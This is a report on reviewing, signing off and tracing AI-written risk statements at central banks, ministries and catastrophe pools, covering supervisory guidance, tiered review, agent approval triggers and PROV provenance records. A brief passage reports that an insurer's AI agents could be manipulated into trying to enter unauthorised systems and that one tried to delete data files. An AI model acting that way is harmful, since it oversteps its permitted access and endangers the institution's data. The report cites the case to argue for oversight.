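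*BIABench* (2026) compared six agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, on biological image analysis. Scores for three attempts at the same task differed by more than 0.2 in 40% of cases. On their best attempts, five of the six agents scored within 0.04 of one another, but the gap grew to 0.18 on their worst. The quality of the working process correlated only weakly with the quality of the result (r = 0.29), so an orderly log was not proof that the answer was right.

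AI agents are better at reproducing the direction of a finding than its size. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 reanalysed the data from published studies. They reached the same conclusion in 80% to 83% of cases, but came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect in only 24% to 34%. A mismatch does not necessarily mean the model made an error, because the published analysis may be wrong or poorly described. Still, a catastrophe pool deciding how much reinsurance to buy needs to know how large a loss could be, not just that losses are rising.

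*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) ran an agent repeatedly on 11 datasets and found that its conclusions varied less than those of human analysts but were not always reliable. On one dataset, the agent's average answer indicated an effect, but its answers overlapped too much with those it gave on random noise to be good evidence of one.

AI systems often go wrong when planning an analysis or drawing conclusions from its results. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents could rediscover published research findings. The best system, Claude Code, had an average F1 score of 46.7, and most failures came from those two stages.

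### Better models, source retrieval and code

Newer models answer more factual questions correctly, but they are not always more faithful to a supplied document. On *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests from Google, the company's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions answered from memory (76.4%, up from 63.2%) and with a search tool (83.8%, up from 63.9%). It scored lower on answers that had to rely on a supplied document (69.0%, down from 74.2%). On the same document test, GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. Google DeepMind (2025) announced these results in December, and laboratories have since released stronger models.

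The record on computer code is similar. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages they named did not exist. In an earlier study, commercial models averaged 5.2%, but the best 2024 model had already reached 3.6%.

Retrieval helps most with invented content because it gives the model a real fact to use instead of a guess, but the gains can be small. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) tested 1,800 summaries of clinical trials and found that unsupported claims were the most common failure. Adding material from a medical research database raised an automated faithfulness score by only 0.013. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), a more distant comparison, had GPT-5.4 write diary entries about a person's documented life. All 60 entries failed a factual check when the model had no sources, and 83% still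 failed when it had relevant excerpts and instructions to use only what they supported.

Retrieval does much less to prevent dropped qualifications and over-general conclusions. In the studies by Peters and Chin-Yee and by Belem and colleagues, the models had the source text in the prompt and still changed its meaning.

Using code for calculations removes most arithmetic errors and makes an analysis repeatable, but the code may still calculate the wrong thing. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) notes that an agent may run a valid database query on a field it has misunderstood. If an agent mistakes losses after reinsurance for losses before reinsurance, the code will total the wrong column without making an arithmetic error.

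### Why fewer errors may not reduce harm

The number of errors that reach readers depends on how many the tool makes and how many of those staff catch. Suppose an institution produces 1,000 AI summaries a year and 10% contain a serious error. Staff check every summary and catch 80% of the errors, so 20 get through. A better tool then cuts the error rate to 3%, but staff have come to trust it and check only one summary in four. At the same catch rate, they find 6 of the 30 errors, and 24 get through. To release no more errors than before, they would have to check about 42% of the summaries.

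These numbers are hypothetical, but automation bias will probably lead people to check somewhat less. A count of errors also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. Leaving out the qualifier "wind only" in a decision about reserves could do more damage than a dozen wrong dates.

### What remains unmeasured

No published error rates appear to exist for AI summaries of catastrophe-model output or fiscal risk reports. Belem and colleagues say their work did not cover finance. Wash, in *The Rise (and Perils) of AI Summaries in Search Engine Results*, warns fellow actuaries about hallucination rates of 1.8% to 7.8% among leading models, but those figures come from a general test of article summaries.

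It is hard to predict whether rates for risk results would be higher or lower. Loss tables are shorter and more regular than most of the articles in Vectara's test, which should help, but their meaning depends on labels and footnotes, and models often lose such qualifications. The existing rates also use different units. Vectara counts summaries with at least one unsupported statement, while Belem and colleagues count sentences or claims. If each sentence had a 3% chance of error and the errors were independent, a ten-sentence summary would have a 26% chance of containing at least one.

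A better test could follow the example of company reporting, where *LEDGER* (2026) pairs full annual reports, with a median length of 124 pages, with about 30 figures per company and year from official filings. A version for catastrophe risk could use model runs whose settings and losses the testers know. Specialists would also have to list the conditions attached to each figure. The test should include summaries by human analysts, whose error rate on this material is also unknown, and measure how many errors reviewers catch in the AI and human summaries.

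## Deciding which outputs need review and who signs them

An institution cannot check every AI output with equal care, so it has to decide beforehand which outputs need a second reader and who may release them. Staff list the ways they use AI, then rank the outputs by how serious an error would be and name the person who can approve or refuse the release of each kind. Supervisors and governments have published guidance on these steps, but little of it binds the central banks, finance ministries and catastrophe pools that estimate systemic risk.

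### Listing the uses

The list needs a separate entry for each use, because one tool can do jobs of very different importance. Staff at the hypothetical catastrophe pool might use the same chatbot to tidy meeting notes and to summarise storm losses. If the list had a single entry for the chatbot, both jobs would get the same level of review.

The Financial Stability Board coordinates national financial authorities. Its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists details that a financial institution might record about each use of AI, including its approved and prohibited applications, data sources, assumptions and limitations, dependence on other systems, test results, and the people responsible. Some large international banks keep this information in dedicated software that also tracks approvals, while some banks with fewer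 AI uses rely on spreadsheets. A spreadsheet is probably enough for a catastrophe pool or a small team in a ministry.

Most of these details concern the AI system rather than the people who read its output. To prevent unreviewed claims, an institution should also record where each output goes, including any dashboard or report that reuses it, and who may release it. The pool's analyst might have treated the loss summary as a note for colleagues, but an entry showing that it fed the dashboard would have revealed a much larger audience.

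AI agents need longer entries. Some banks record which tools an agent can use and its limits, according to the FSB. Others "certify" an agent that several teams share, approving it for use within defined boundaries. Certification validates the agent itself, so someone still has to review its output.

A survey of approved software will miss some uses, because many officials draft and summarise with general-purpose tools that nobody has registered. An institution can find these uses by asking staff how they drafted each passage in recent board papers and dashboards. Staff will be more candid if managers promise not to punish past use.

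### Ranking outputs by consequence

Five factors help determine how much review an output needs: the harm if it is wrong, whether that harm is reversible, the size of the audience, the autonomy of the AI system, and the ease of checking. The illustrative method below scores each factor from 1 to 3. No supervisor prescribes these scores.

| Factor | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
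| Harm if wrong | Some wasted time | A costly mistake that the institution can absorb | Too little money for a disaster or crisis |
| Reversibility | Staff can correct the error before anyone acts on it | Staff can correct it later, at a cost | Nobody can undo the decision or reach everyone who read the error |
| Audience | A few named colleagues | Other departments, the board or a supervisor | The public |
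| Autonomy | A person requests one output and reads it | An agent carries out several steps, and a person reads the result | The system releases its output before anyone reads it |
| Ease of checking | Minutes, against one document | Hours, against several sources | Days, or a new model run |

An output with a total of 5 to 7 gets light review, one with 8 to 11 gets standard review, and one with 12 or more gets full review. Any output that scores 3 for harm gets full review, whatever its total. The next table applies the method to five outputs from the pool.

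| Output | Harm | Reversibility | Audience | Autonomy | Checking | Total | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note of an internal planning meeting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Light |
| Summary of new storm research for other departments | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 | Standard |
| Nightly caption on a staff dashboard of storm claims | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 | Standard |
| Board paper paragraph on how much reinsurance to buy | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 10 | Full |
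| Loss estimate on the pool's website | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 14 | Full |

A wrong dashboard caption might send too few claims handlers to one town for a day, while a wrong board paragraph could leave the pool unable to pay claims after a storm. The two outputs have the same total because the paragraph's low score for autonomy offsets its high score for harm, so the method needs the separate rule for harm.

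In light review, the person who asked for the output compares it with its source and sends it under their own name. Standard review adds a check by a colleague who did not produce the output, and the owner of the report or dashboard then releases it. Full review requires a check by a specialist who understands the underlying model, and a senior person then decides whether to release the output.

Nobody is likely to read a caption every night before it appears, so the dashboard's owner could instead approve a fixed sentence with gaps for the figures. If a caption used any other wording, or a figure changed by more than a set amount, the system would hold the caption until someone had read it. This lowers the autonomy score from 3 for the captions most likely to be wrong.

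A score applies to only one use of the text. If the same dashboard showed the 1-in-200-year loss, which the board uses to set reserves, the caption for that figure would score 3 for harm and need full review. The caption on the pool's "Maximum storm loss" tile was of this kind. Staff therefore need to score a passage again when they copy it into a document with a wider audience or a more important purpose.

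The person who produces an output has a reason to score it low, since a low score means less work. A colleague in the risk department could set the scores instead, using the higher score if people disagree. That colleague should also revisit the score when an agent gets access to new tools or new instructions, because either may change what the agent can do.

### Naming the person who may release

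Each entry on the list should name one person who may release the output, and a deputy for absences. If the entry names a department or committee instead, each member can assume that another has checked. The named person has to sign before the output is first released. The pool's "maximum" claim was first released on the dashboard, not in the board paper.

A reviewer judges whether a statement matches the evidence, and the person who releases it decides whether the institution should make the statement, given what the reviewer found. For a published loss estimate, different people should do these two jobs, because someone facing a publication deadline may be tempted to overlook a problem. The person who releases the estimate should see the reviewer's conclusion and any disagreement about it.

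Britain adopted a version of named responsibility after the failed rail competition of 2012. Nicholas Macpherson's review of government models recommended a single senior responsible owner for each business-critical model. When officials used such a model to advise ministers, the owner was to be satisfied that its users understood its main assumptions and limitations and were using the results appropriately. This last duty comes close to responsibility for an institutional claim, because it covers how people use a result as well as how they calculated it.

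Approval should apply to the exact wording the reviewer saw. A web editor or press officer often makes the last changes to a text and may use an AI tool to shorten it. This can introduce errors after the review, as may have happened at ENISA. To prevent this, any change to a sentence containing a result should send it back to the reviewer.

Naming a reviewer achieves little if that person has no time to read the output or no power to refuse it. The FSB says in its draft that the people overseeing AI need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It also suggests assigning staff who did not help develop an AI use to monitor it, and recording who is responsible at each stage. Incentive may be harder for the pool to provide than ability or authority, because a chief risk officer who delays a board paper is more visible than one who lets a flawed sentence through.

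### How far the rules bind

Several official documents bear on AI-written risk statements. Three US banking agencies revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, later gave its examiners a separate framework for AI. Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, has Guideline E-23 on model risk. In Britain, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has supervisory statement SS1/23, and civil servants have the Aqua Book. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act contains a disclosure duty.

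| Document | Who it applies to | Whether it covers AI-written summaries | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | No, it excludes generative and agentic AI | Not enforceable |
| OCC examiner framework | Banks that the OCC examines | Yes | Illustrative, with no new requirement |
| FSB sound practices | Financial institutions of all types | Yes | Voluntary |
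| PRA SS1/23 | UK banks with approval to use internal models for capital | Possibly, since its definition of a model includes qualitative output | Supervisory expectation since May 2024 |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | Canadian banks and insurers under federal supervision | Possibly, since its definition of a model includes AI methods | Supervisory expectation from 1 May 2027 |
| Aqua Book | UK government analysis | Yes, when the summary is part of the analysis | Government guidance |
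| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Organisations that publish AI text about matters of public interest | Yes, if published | Law since 2 August 2026 |

Most of these documents are written for supervised firms. A central bank can ask a commercial bank to follow guidance that does not apply to the central bank's own economists, and a catastrophe pool's legal form determines whether any of the documents cover it. Both kinds of institution can still use the methods, and a central bank may find it hard to defend applying lower standards to its own AI use than it expects of banks.

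### Supervisors' guidance on models

The US agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A bank's stress test usually meets this definition. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the agencies' guidance on 17 April, explains that generative and agentic AI are out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A language model that only summarises stress test results might fall outside the definition anyway, because it produces text rather than quantitative estimates.

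The definition also leaves out simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. The calculations behind *Growth in a Time of Debt* were mostly averages in a spreadsheet, so a US bank could follow the guidance closely without checking similar work. The OCC adds that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from the guidance. The agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, so their approach may change.

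The OCC's examiner framework partly fills this gap. It covers generative and agentic AI, under the name "super intelligence", and includes four illustrative risk tiers. Examiners may consider a use's possible consequences, how much decision-making the bank has handed to the AI, and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. This is a sensible way to rank actions, but it could lead a bank to underrate an internal draft that the board then relies on to set capital.

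The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The note does not include the name of anyone readers can contact about an error.

The PRA defines a model more broadly. Under SS1/23, the inputs and outputs can be qualitative, so a bank could reasonably include a language model that writes risk summaries. The PRA expects banks to keep an inventory of their models, place each one in a tier by importance and complexity, and give a senior manager overall responsibility for the model risk framework. That manager is responsible for the system of controls, so a bank still needs to name someone who can release a particular statement.

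OSFI's guideline is the closest fit for catastrophe insurers because it covers insurers as well as banks and includes AI methods in its definition of a model. Under the guideline, an institution rates each model's risk on factors that include autonomy, then decides how much testing, approval and monitoring the model needs. For European insurers, EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI governance also takes a proportionate approach and covers human oversight and record-keeping.

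These documents mainly cover models and AI systems, with much less on individual statements about their results, so an institution needs to rank outputs as well as models.

### When an AI agent must ask for approval

The FSB published the final version of its sound practices on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the 12 practices, four on governance across an organisation and eight on managing AI from development to retirement. They are voluntary, and smaller institutions can adapt them. Supervisors are still likely to draw on them, according to Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft.

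The draft describes several forms of human oversight. A person can approve every decision, which the FSB considers suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. Alternatively, a person can step in only when a system reports low confidence or an alert appears, or can set an agent's limits and keep the power to stop it. La Prensa's *El Consejo de Estabilidad Financiera insta a los bancos* reports that the final version still includes approval of every decision for some uses, with health insurance claims as an example. Individual approval also suits published loss estimates, because an institution releases few of them and a day's delay rarely matters as much as a wrong number.

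The main change on human approval is firmer guidance on agents. In June, the FSB suggested that firms define which actions an agent may not take and which need human approval at "appropriate checkpoints", such as high-risk actions or steps beyond the agent's original task. Under the final version, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB made the changes after feedback on the draft and growing interest in agents among financial institutions.

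A trigger has to be specific enough for software to apply. For an agent that prepares the pool's loss summary, the pool could require approval in these cases:

- the agent wants to exclude records or change a model setting
- the main loss figure differs from last year's by more than 5%
- the summary gives a cause for a change
- the agent is about to send the text outside the modelling team.

The rule on model settings would have required approval if an agent had switched off coastal flooding. The 14% rise in the loss estimate and the unsupported claim about property values would each have prompted a review too. None of these rules would reliably catch the word "maximum", so the pool would still need someone to read the summary.

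The FSB also removed a suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the replacement text, quoted by CNA, it warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. The comparison to employees could have encouraged managers to delegate to an agent as they would to a junior analyst. An analyst who understands what reinsurance is for will probably ask before leaving out flood losses, but an agent told to produce a clean table might leave them out without asking because missing rows made the table untidy.

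Approving an agent's text does not prevent harm the agent could do while preparing it. DIGIT describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer tested its AI agents and found that people could manipulate them into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The pool should therefore give an agent read-only access to the model results it needs, so that a reviewer can compare its summary with the unaltered results.

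### Proportionate assurance in the Aqua Book

The Aqua Book, the UK government's guidance on producing good-quality analysis, is more useful to a finance ministry than most bank guidance because it covers the whole path from a question to the advice ministers receive. Fiscal institutions also have their own practices for publishing forecasts and risk estimates.

The current edition describes four roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis and explains what decision it will inform. The analyst does the work and documents it, and an assurer who is independent of the analyst checks it. The approver examines the work of both and confirms to the commissioner that the assurance was adequate. One person can fill more than one role in a small project, but analysts should not assure their own work.

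A language model does not fit any of these roles, since it cannot answer for its work. Someone who asks a model to summarise a stress test is the analyst for that summary, even if the model wrote all of it. They should be able to explain each sentence to the assurer. If the model introduced a claim they do not understand, that claim is not ready for review.

Roles can also go unfilled when AI makes analysis easy to produce. A minister's adviser who would once have commissioned a calculation can now ask a chatbot for it and put the answer straight into a briefing. The adviser is then both commissioner and analyst, and nobody fills the other two roles. A ministry could require an assurer for any AI-produced figure that goes to a minister, whichever department it comes from.

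Assurance should be proportionate to the importance of the decision and the complexity of the analysis. A quick calculation for an internal discussion may need only a colleague's check, while a model that determines billions in spending may need outside experts. When there is too little time for the usual checks, analysts should tell the commissioner which ones are missing. This is better than delaying urgent advice or pretending it is finished, provided the warning stays with the result.

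The guidance does not settle who may release text that others later write about an analysis. For example, an approver may accept a stress test and its technical report, and a communications team may then use AI to draft a press release. The press release needs its own entry on the list. Someone familiar with the stress test should review it, because the most serious mistakes, such as presenting a scenario as a forecast, can look like good plain English.

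### Human review under the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the AI Act gives some publishers a legal reason to record their review. Organisations that use AI to generate or alter text, and publish that text to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that use. The article separately requires disclosure of deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made images, audio or video.

The duty to disclose AI text does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for its publication. An institution that accepts responsibility without reviewing the text does not qualify for this exemption. Certain uses in law enforcement are also exempt.

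The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Amendments to the Act that took effect in July postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems but did not move this date. Companies that break the transparency rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover (whichever is higher, for large companies). Each EU country decides how far such fines apply to its public authorities.

If the catastrophe pool operated in the EU, an AI-written page about storm losses on its website would probably count as text on a matter of public interest. The pool could either label the page as AI-generated or have someone review it and take editorial responsibility. Article 50(4) does not apply to a board paper that stays inside the pool, because the paper is not published, even though a mistake in it could be just as expensive.

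The exemption does not guarantee accuracy, because Article 50(4) does not specify how thoroughly someone must review a text, what they must check it against, or what qualifications they need. A web editor might read the pool's page for tone and grammar and leave "maximum" in place. Lawyers could argue about whether that review was enough to avoid the label, but it would plainly be inadequate for a reader deciding whether the pool could pay its claims.

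The responsible party can also be an organisation, so the pool could meet that condition without naming an individual. It should still name someone internally and keep evidence of the review, because it may need to prove that the exemption applied. Even when exempt, the pool could choose to disclose its AI use, which ENISA's 2026 policy requires of the agency's staff. Readers who know that AI helped draft a report can check its references more carefully.

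### Delay, formality and the case for tiers

Sign-off takes time, and some risk analysis has to be quick. After an earthquake, a finance ministry may need a loss estimate within hours to decide how much emergency money to release. An approval process designed for annual reports would be too slow. GFMA (2026), a trade body for large financial firms, responded to the FSB's draft by asking for a principles-based and proportionate approach instead of prescriptive rules. Its members would bear the costs of stricter rules, but they also know where a uniform process would waste time. Avoiding AI has drawbacks too, and the FSB's final report mentions weaker competitiveness and a reduced ability to detect and manage cyber threats, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

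A slow approval process can make unreviewed output more common. Staff who expect to wait a week for approval may use a chatbot without mentioning it, or present an AI draft as their own. The output then goes unreviewed, and the institution has no record that AI was used.

Tiers reduce the time spent on review. Suppose the pool produces 1,000 AI outputs a year, and 700 need five minutes of light review, 250 need half an hour of standard review and 50 need four hours of full review. The total is about 383 hours. Giving every output half an hour would take 500 hours, and the most important outputs would get only an eighth of the review time they need. Giving every output four hours would take 4,000 hours, the work of more than two full-time employees. These numbers are invented, but tiers will save a lot of time wherever most outputs are minor.

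Tiers depend on accurate ranking, however. If ten of the 700 outputs in the lowest tier actually needed full review, no independent reviewer would see them. The pool could have the risk department examine 20 randomly chosen low-tier outputs each month. Over a year, these checks would have a 98.5% chance of finding at least one of the ten, but would find only three or four on average. If the department finds one, it should therefore look for others from the same use.

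For urgent work, the pool could let a named person release an estimate before review is complete. That person would record which checks remained, and a reviewer would finish them by a fixed time. The estimate should carry a plain warning, such as "preliminary, flood losses not included". Readers will still attribute the figure to the pool, so the person releasing it needs to be senior enough to accept that risk.

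The objection that sign-off becomes a formality is harder to answer. South Africa's cabinet approved a draft policy without catching its invented sources, apparently because nobody involved had the job of checking them. Adding more signatures to such a process could make it worse, because each signer would have more reason to rely on the others.

The FSB draft warns against "tick-the-box" oversight and suggests investigating cases where people always approve what an agent recommends. It also proposes performance measures that reward the quality of a reviewer's decisions. An institution can interpret an unbroken run of approvals if it knows roughly how often its AI tool makes mistakes. If 10% of drafts contain a serious error and the reviewer catches them all, the chance of 30 approvals in a row is only about 4%. A longer run probably means that the tool has improved or, more worryingly, that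 the reviewer has stopped checking the drafts.

The same data can show that a tier is too strict. If reviewers have found no serious errors in 200 research summaries, and an independent check of a sample confirms this, the pool might move those summaries to light review and use the time elsewhere. Managers should be slower to relax the review of loss estimates, because one missed error could cost more than years of checking.

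No published experiment appears to compare tiered review with uniform review for AI-written risk statements. The case for tiers is that review takes people's time and that some outputs can do much more harm than others, both of which are fairly clear. It is much less certain how many errors a signature prevents. That probably depends more on whether the signer has the source open, enough time to read it and permission to say no than on how senior they are.

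## Recording where each statement came from

A provenance record shows which data, model run, prompt, software version and people produced a statement. A reviewer can use it to find the source of a sentence within minutes, and someone who doubts the sentence a year later can still find out how it was produced.

A single note for a whole document, such as "drafted by an analyst with AI and approved by a colleague", is not detailed enough for risk reporting. The hypothetical catastrophe pool's board paper claimed that reserves and reinsurance of €2.5 billion covered the maximum storm loss of €2.4 billion. That claim needs four separate entries, for the sum from the accounts, the result from a storm model, the word that a language model added, and the author's own judgement that the pool was safe.

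### Fields for a single statement

Staff begin by splitting a sentence into its separate claims. The AI summary behind the pool's dashboard read, "The pool's maximum 1-in-200-year loss is €2.4 billion, up 14% because of higher property values".

| Statement within the sentence | Source |
|---|---|
| The 1-in-200-year loss is €2.4 billion | This year's figure in the analyst's table |
| This is the pool's maximum loss | None |
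| The loss rose by 14% | Calculated from two rounded figures in the table |
| Higher property values caused the rise | None |

An analyst filling in the right-hand column would have found the two unsupported statements before any reviewer saw the text. A smaller problem is that last year's figure of €2.1 billion is rounded. The actual figure could be anywhere from €2.05 billion to €2.15 billion, so the true rise to €2,387 million is between 11% and 16%. The record should point to the unrounded results.

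The next table lists the fields to store for each statement, filled in for a corrected caption.

| Field | Entry for the pool's caption |
|---|---|
| Statement, in its exact wording | "1-in-200-year wind loss before reinsurance: €2.4bn" |
| Source passage or table cell | Loss table, cell C4 |
| Dataset version | Insured homes at 31 December, version 3 |
| Model run | Run 417, settings file 12 |
| Prompt | Prompt 88, in full, with any attached files and standing instructions |
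| AI system and version | The provider's dated version name, not just "the chatbot" |
| Settings | Temperature, and the tools the model could use |
| Code | The version of the script that made the table |
| Person | The analyst who requested the caption, and the reviewer |
| Time | When the model produced the caption, and when the reviewer approved it |
| Review status | Approved, for this wording only |

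Limitations, such as the missing flood losses, belong in fields beside these. If a person wrote the statement without AI, the AI fields should read "none", because a blank could also mean that nobody filled them in. "Unknown" is also a useful entry because it shows the reviewer that part of the history is missing.

The software that sends the prompt can fill in most fields, and it will make fewer mistakes than someone typing them from memory. It usually cannot identify the source cell reliably, because a model may receive a whole table and use one number from it. A person has to confirm which cell the statement came from.

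### The W3C PROV standard

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general format for provenance in 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a chart or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

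Named relations connect entities, activities and agents. An activity "used" one entity, and another entity "wasGeneratedBy" the activity. An activity "wasAssociatedWith" an agent, who may have "actedOnBehalfOf" another agent.

In *PROV Model Primer*, Gil and Miles (2013) show how a reader could use such a record. In their example, a blogger called Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She uses the record to trace the chart back to figures grouped by region, and those figures to a government dataset and a list of regions. She also learns that Derek grouped the data and drew the chart on behalf of Chart Generators Inc. She therefore knows which steps could have introduced the error and whom to ask.

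The pool's caption looks like this in PROV-N, the standard's notation for human readers. A hyphen marks an omitted optional detail. The example leaves out the modeller and the script to save space.

```
entity(pool:homes-v3)
entity(pool:settings-12, [pool:coastalFlooding="off"])
entity(pool:run-417, [pool:lossInEURm="2387", pool:yearlyProbability="0.005"])
entity(pool:cell-C4, [prov:value="2.4"])
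entity(pool:prompt-88, [prov:type='prov:Plan'])
entity(pool:caption-88,
  [prov:value="1-in-200-year wind loss before reinsurance: EUR 2.4bn"])

activity(pool:simulation, 2026-02-03T09:00:00, 2026-02-03T13:40:00)
activity(pool:tabulation)
activity(pool:captioning, 2026-02-04T10:12:00, 2026-02-04T10:12:06)
activity(pool:review, 2026-02-04T11:00:00, 2026-02-04T11:20:00,
  [pool:outcome="approved"])

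agent(pool:analyst, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(pool:reviewer, [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(pool:languageModel, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])

used(pool:simulation, pool:homes-v3, -)
used(pool:simulation, pool:settings-12, -)
wasGeneratedBy(pool:run-417, pool:simulation, -)
used(pool:tabulation, pool:run-417, -)
wasGeneratedBy(pool:cell-C4, pool:tabulation, -)
used(pool:captioning, pool:cell-C4, -)
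wasGeneratedBy(pool:caption-88, pool:captioning, -)
wasDerivedFrom(pool:caption-88, pool:cell-C4)
used(pool:review, pool:caption-88, -)

wasAssociatedWith(pool:tabulation, pool:analyst, -)
wasAssociatedWith(pool:captioning, pool:languageModel, pool:prompt-88)
wasAssociatedWith(pool:review, pool:reviewer, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(pool:languageModel, pool:analyst)
```

A board member who wants to know whether the figure includes flooding can follow the relations back from the caption to the cell, the run and the settings file, which shows that coastal flooding is turned off. The prompt appears as a "plan", PROV's term for the steps an agent intends to follow.

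The last line records that the analyst remains responsible for the caption. PROV allows software, such as the language model, to be an agent, but under Moreau and Missier's definition of delegation, an agent keeps some responsibility for the outcome when another acts on its behalf.

The relation "wasDerivedFrom" needs more care than "used". Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. They do not specify how to establish a derivation. Similarly, a model may receive a table and last year's report and write a sentence that depends on neither. The pool's software could automatically record "used" for everything in the prompt, and add "wasDerivedFrom" only after a person has confirmed that the caption came from the cell.

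The origin of a dashboard's content is also hard to describe, because the content keeps changing. Gil and Miles treat a web page and each of its versions as separate entities, and link every version to the page. The pool can do the same with its tile and each night's caption. If a journalist quotes Tuesday's caption and the tile changes on Wednesday, staff can still find what the journalist read.

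PROV also has "bundles", which record who wrote a set of provenance statements and when. This matters if an AI agent writes its own record, since readers should be able to tell that record from one kept by separate logging software. Free tools for writing these records include the Python library prov. A small team could store the same fields in a spreadsheet and lose little except the ability to exchange records with other systems.

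### BCBS 239 and where an AI summary breaks the chain

Banks have had rules on tracing risk figures for more than a decade. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, many could not add up their exposures quickly or accurately. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, responded in 2013 with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, known as BCBS 239. The principles applied first to the largest international banks, which had to comply by January 2016. The principles cover data, key risk models and outsourced work. They do not bind a catastrophe pool or a finance ministry, though either could adopt them.

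Under the principles, a bank keeps a dictionary so that each term means the same thing everywhere. It compares its risk data with the sources, then its reports with the risk data, and explains any differences. It lists the checks it applies to figures and documents every process for combining data, automated or manual. When experts use judgement to fill gaps or interpret results, their reasoning must be clear enough for an independent reviewer to follow. The Committee treats model and stress test results as approximations and expects banks to decide how reliable they need to be.

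The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) asks large euro-area banks for complete and current data lineage, meaning information on how data moves and changes from first capture to final report. This helps a bank trace errors to their source and decide where to put checks. The ECB also expects controls on manual workarounds, such as a check by a second person and a log of every change and sign-off.

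An AI summary breaks this chain in several places. Lineage tracks a figure from one field to the next, but a summary is free text and does not identify the cell each number came from. Reconciliation only checks that €2.4 billion appears in both places, so it does not catch the word "maximum". The data dictionary may define "1-in-200-year loss" exactly, but a model can replace the term with "maximum storm loss", which has no definition. The Committee expects an expert to document interpretations like the explanation about property values, but no expert made this one.

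The pool could repair part of the chain by having software copy each figure from the table into the text, so that the model writes only the words around it. It could treat those words as a manual workaround under the ECB's guide, with a second reader and a log of changes. Both steps would show which parts of the text are traceable data and which the model wrote, but neither would ensure that the wording is correct.

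Full lineage is hard to achieve even without language models. The ECB began a review of 25 large banks in 2016 and found that none had fully followed the Basel Committee's principles for risk data aggregation and reporting. The Committee's newsletter *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), based on talks with supervisors and banks, reports that lineage remains a challenge because systems are old, data is scattered and lineage records take work to keep current. The use of AI to combine risk data is still at an early stage. A pool with one storm model and a few reports has a much easier task than a bank with hundreds of systems.

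### Models that change and answers that vary

Many institutions use hosted models, which run on the provider's computers. The provider can replace the model behind a product name, or change its safety filters and hidden instructions, without the user noticing. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that their test results are tied to a date because models, safeguards and the interfaces for reaching them can all change after an evaluation.

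A record should include the most specific version name the provider offers, any identifier returned with the answer, and the complete answer. The pool could also send the model the same ten summarising tasks every week. A sudden shift in the results would suggest something had changed, although the provider would have to confirm what.

An institution that needs more certainty can run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on its own computers. It can then keep the exact files and a checksum, a short code that changes if the files do. The drawbacks are the cost of the hardware and, for some tasks, a weaker model. Small numerical differences between computers can still occasionally change a word in the output.

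Variation between runs also lets analysts choose the answer they like. Suppose a model gives higher property values as the reason for the pool's rising loss in one answer out of five. An analyst who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that explanation at least once. If the record contains only the chosen answer, a reviewer cannot know that the model gave other explanations or none in the other runs. The software should therefore save every attempt, including those the analyst discarded.

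### What a log shows and what a rerun shows

People checking a claim often need both a log, as evidence of what happened, and a rerun, to test whether the same steps give the same result.

| Question | Stored log | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| What instructions and data did the AI system receive? | Yes | No |
| What did it answer on that day? | Yes | No |
| Does the recorded calculation produce the reported figure? | No | Yes, with the same data, code and settings |
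| How often would the AI system give that answer? | Only if it holds many attempts | Yes, roughly, after many reruns |
| Is the statement true? | No | No |

The answers in the middle column are reliable only if nobody has altered the log. An analyst who can edit the record of their own work could remove an embarrassing prompt, so a different team should control the log, and the system should keep earlier versions of each entry.

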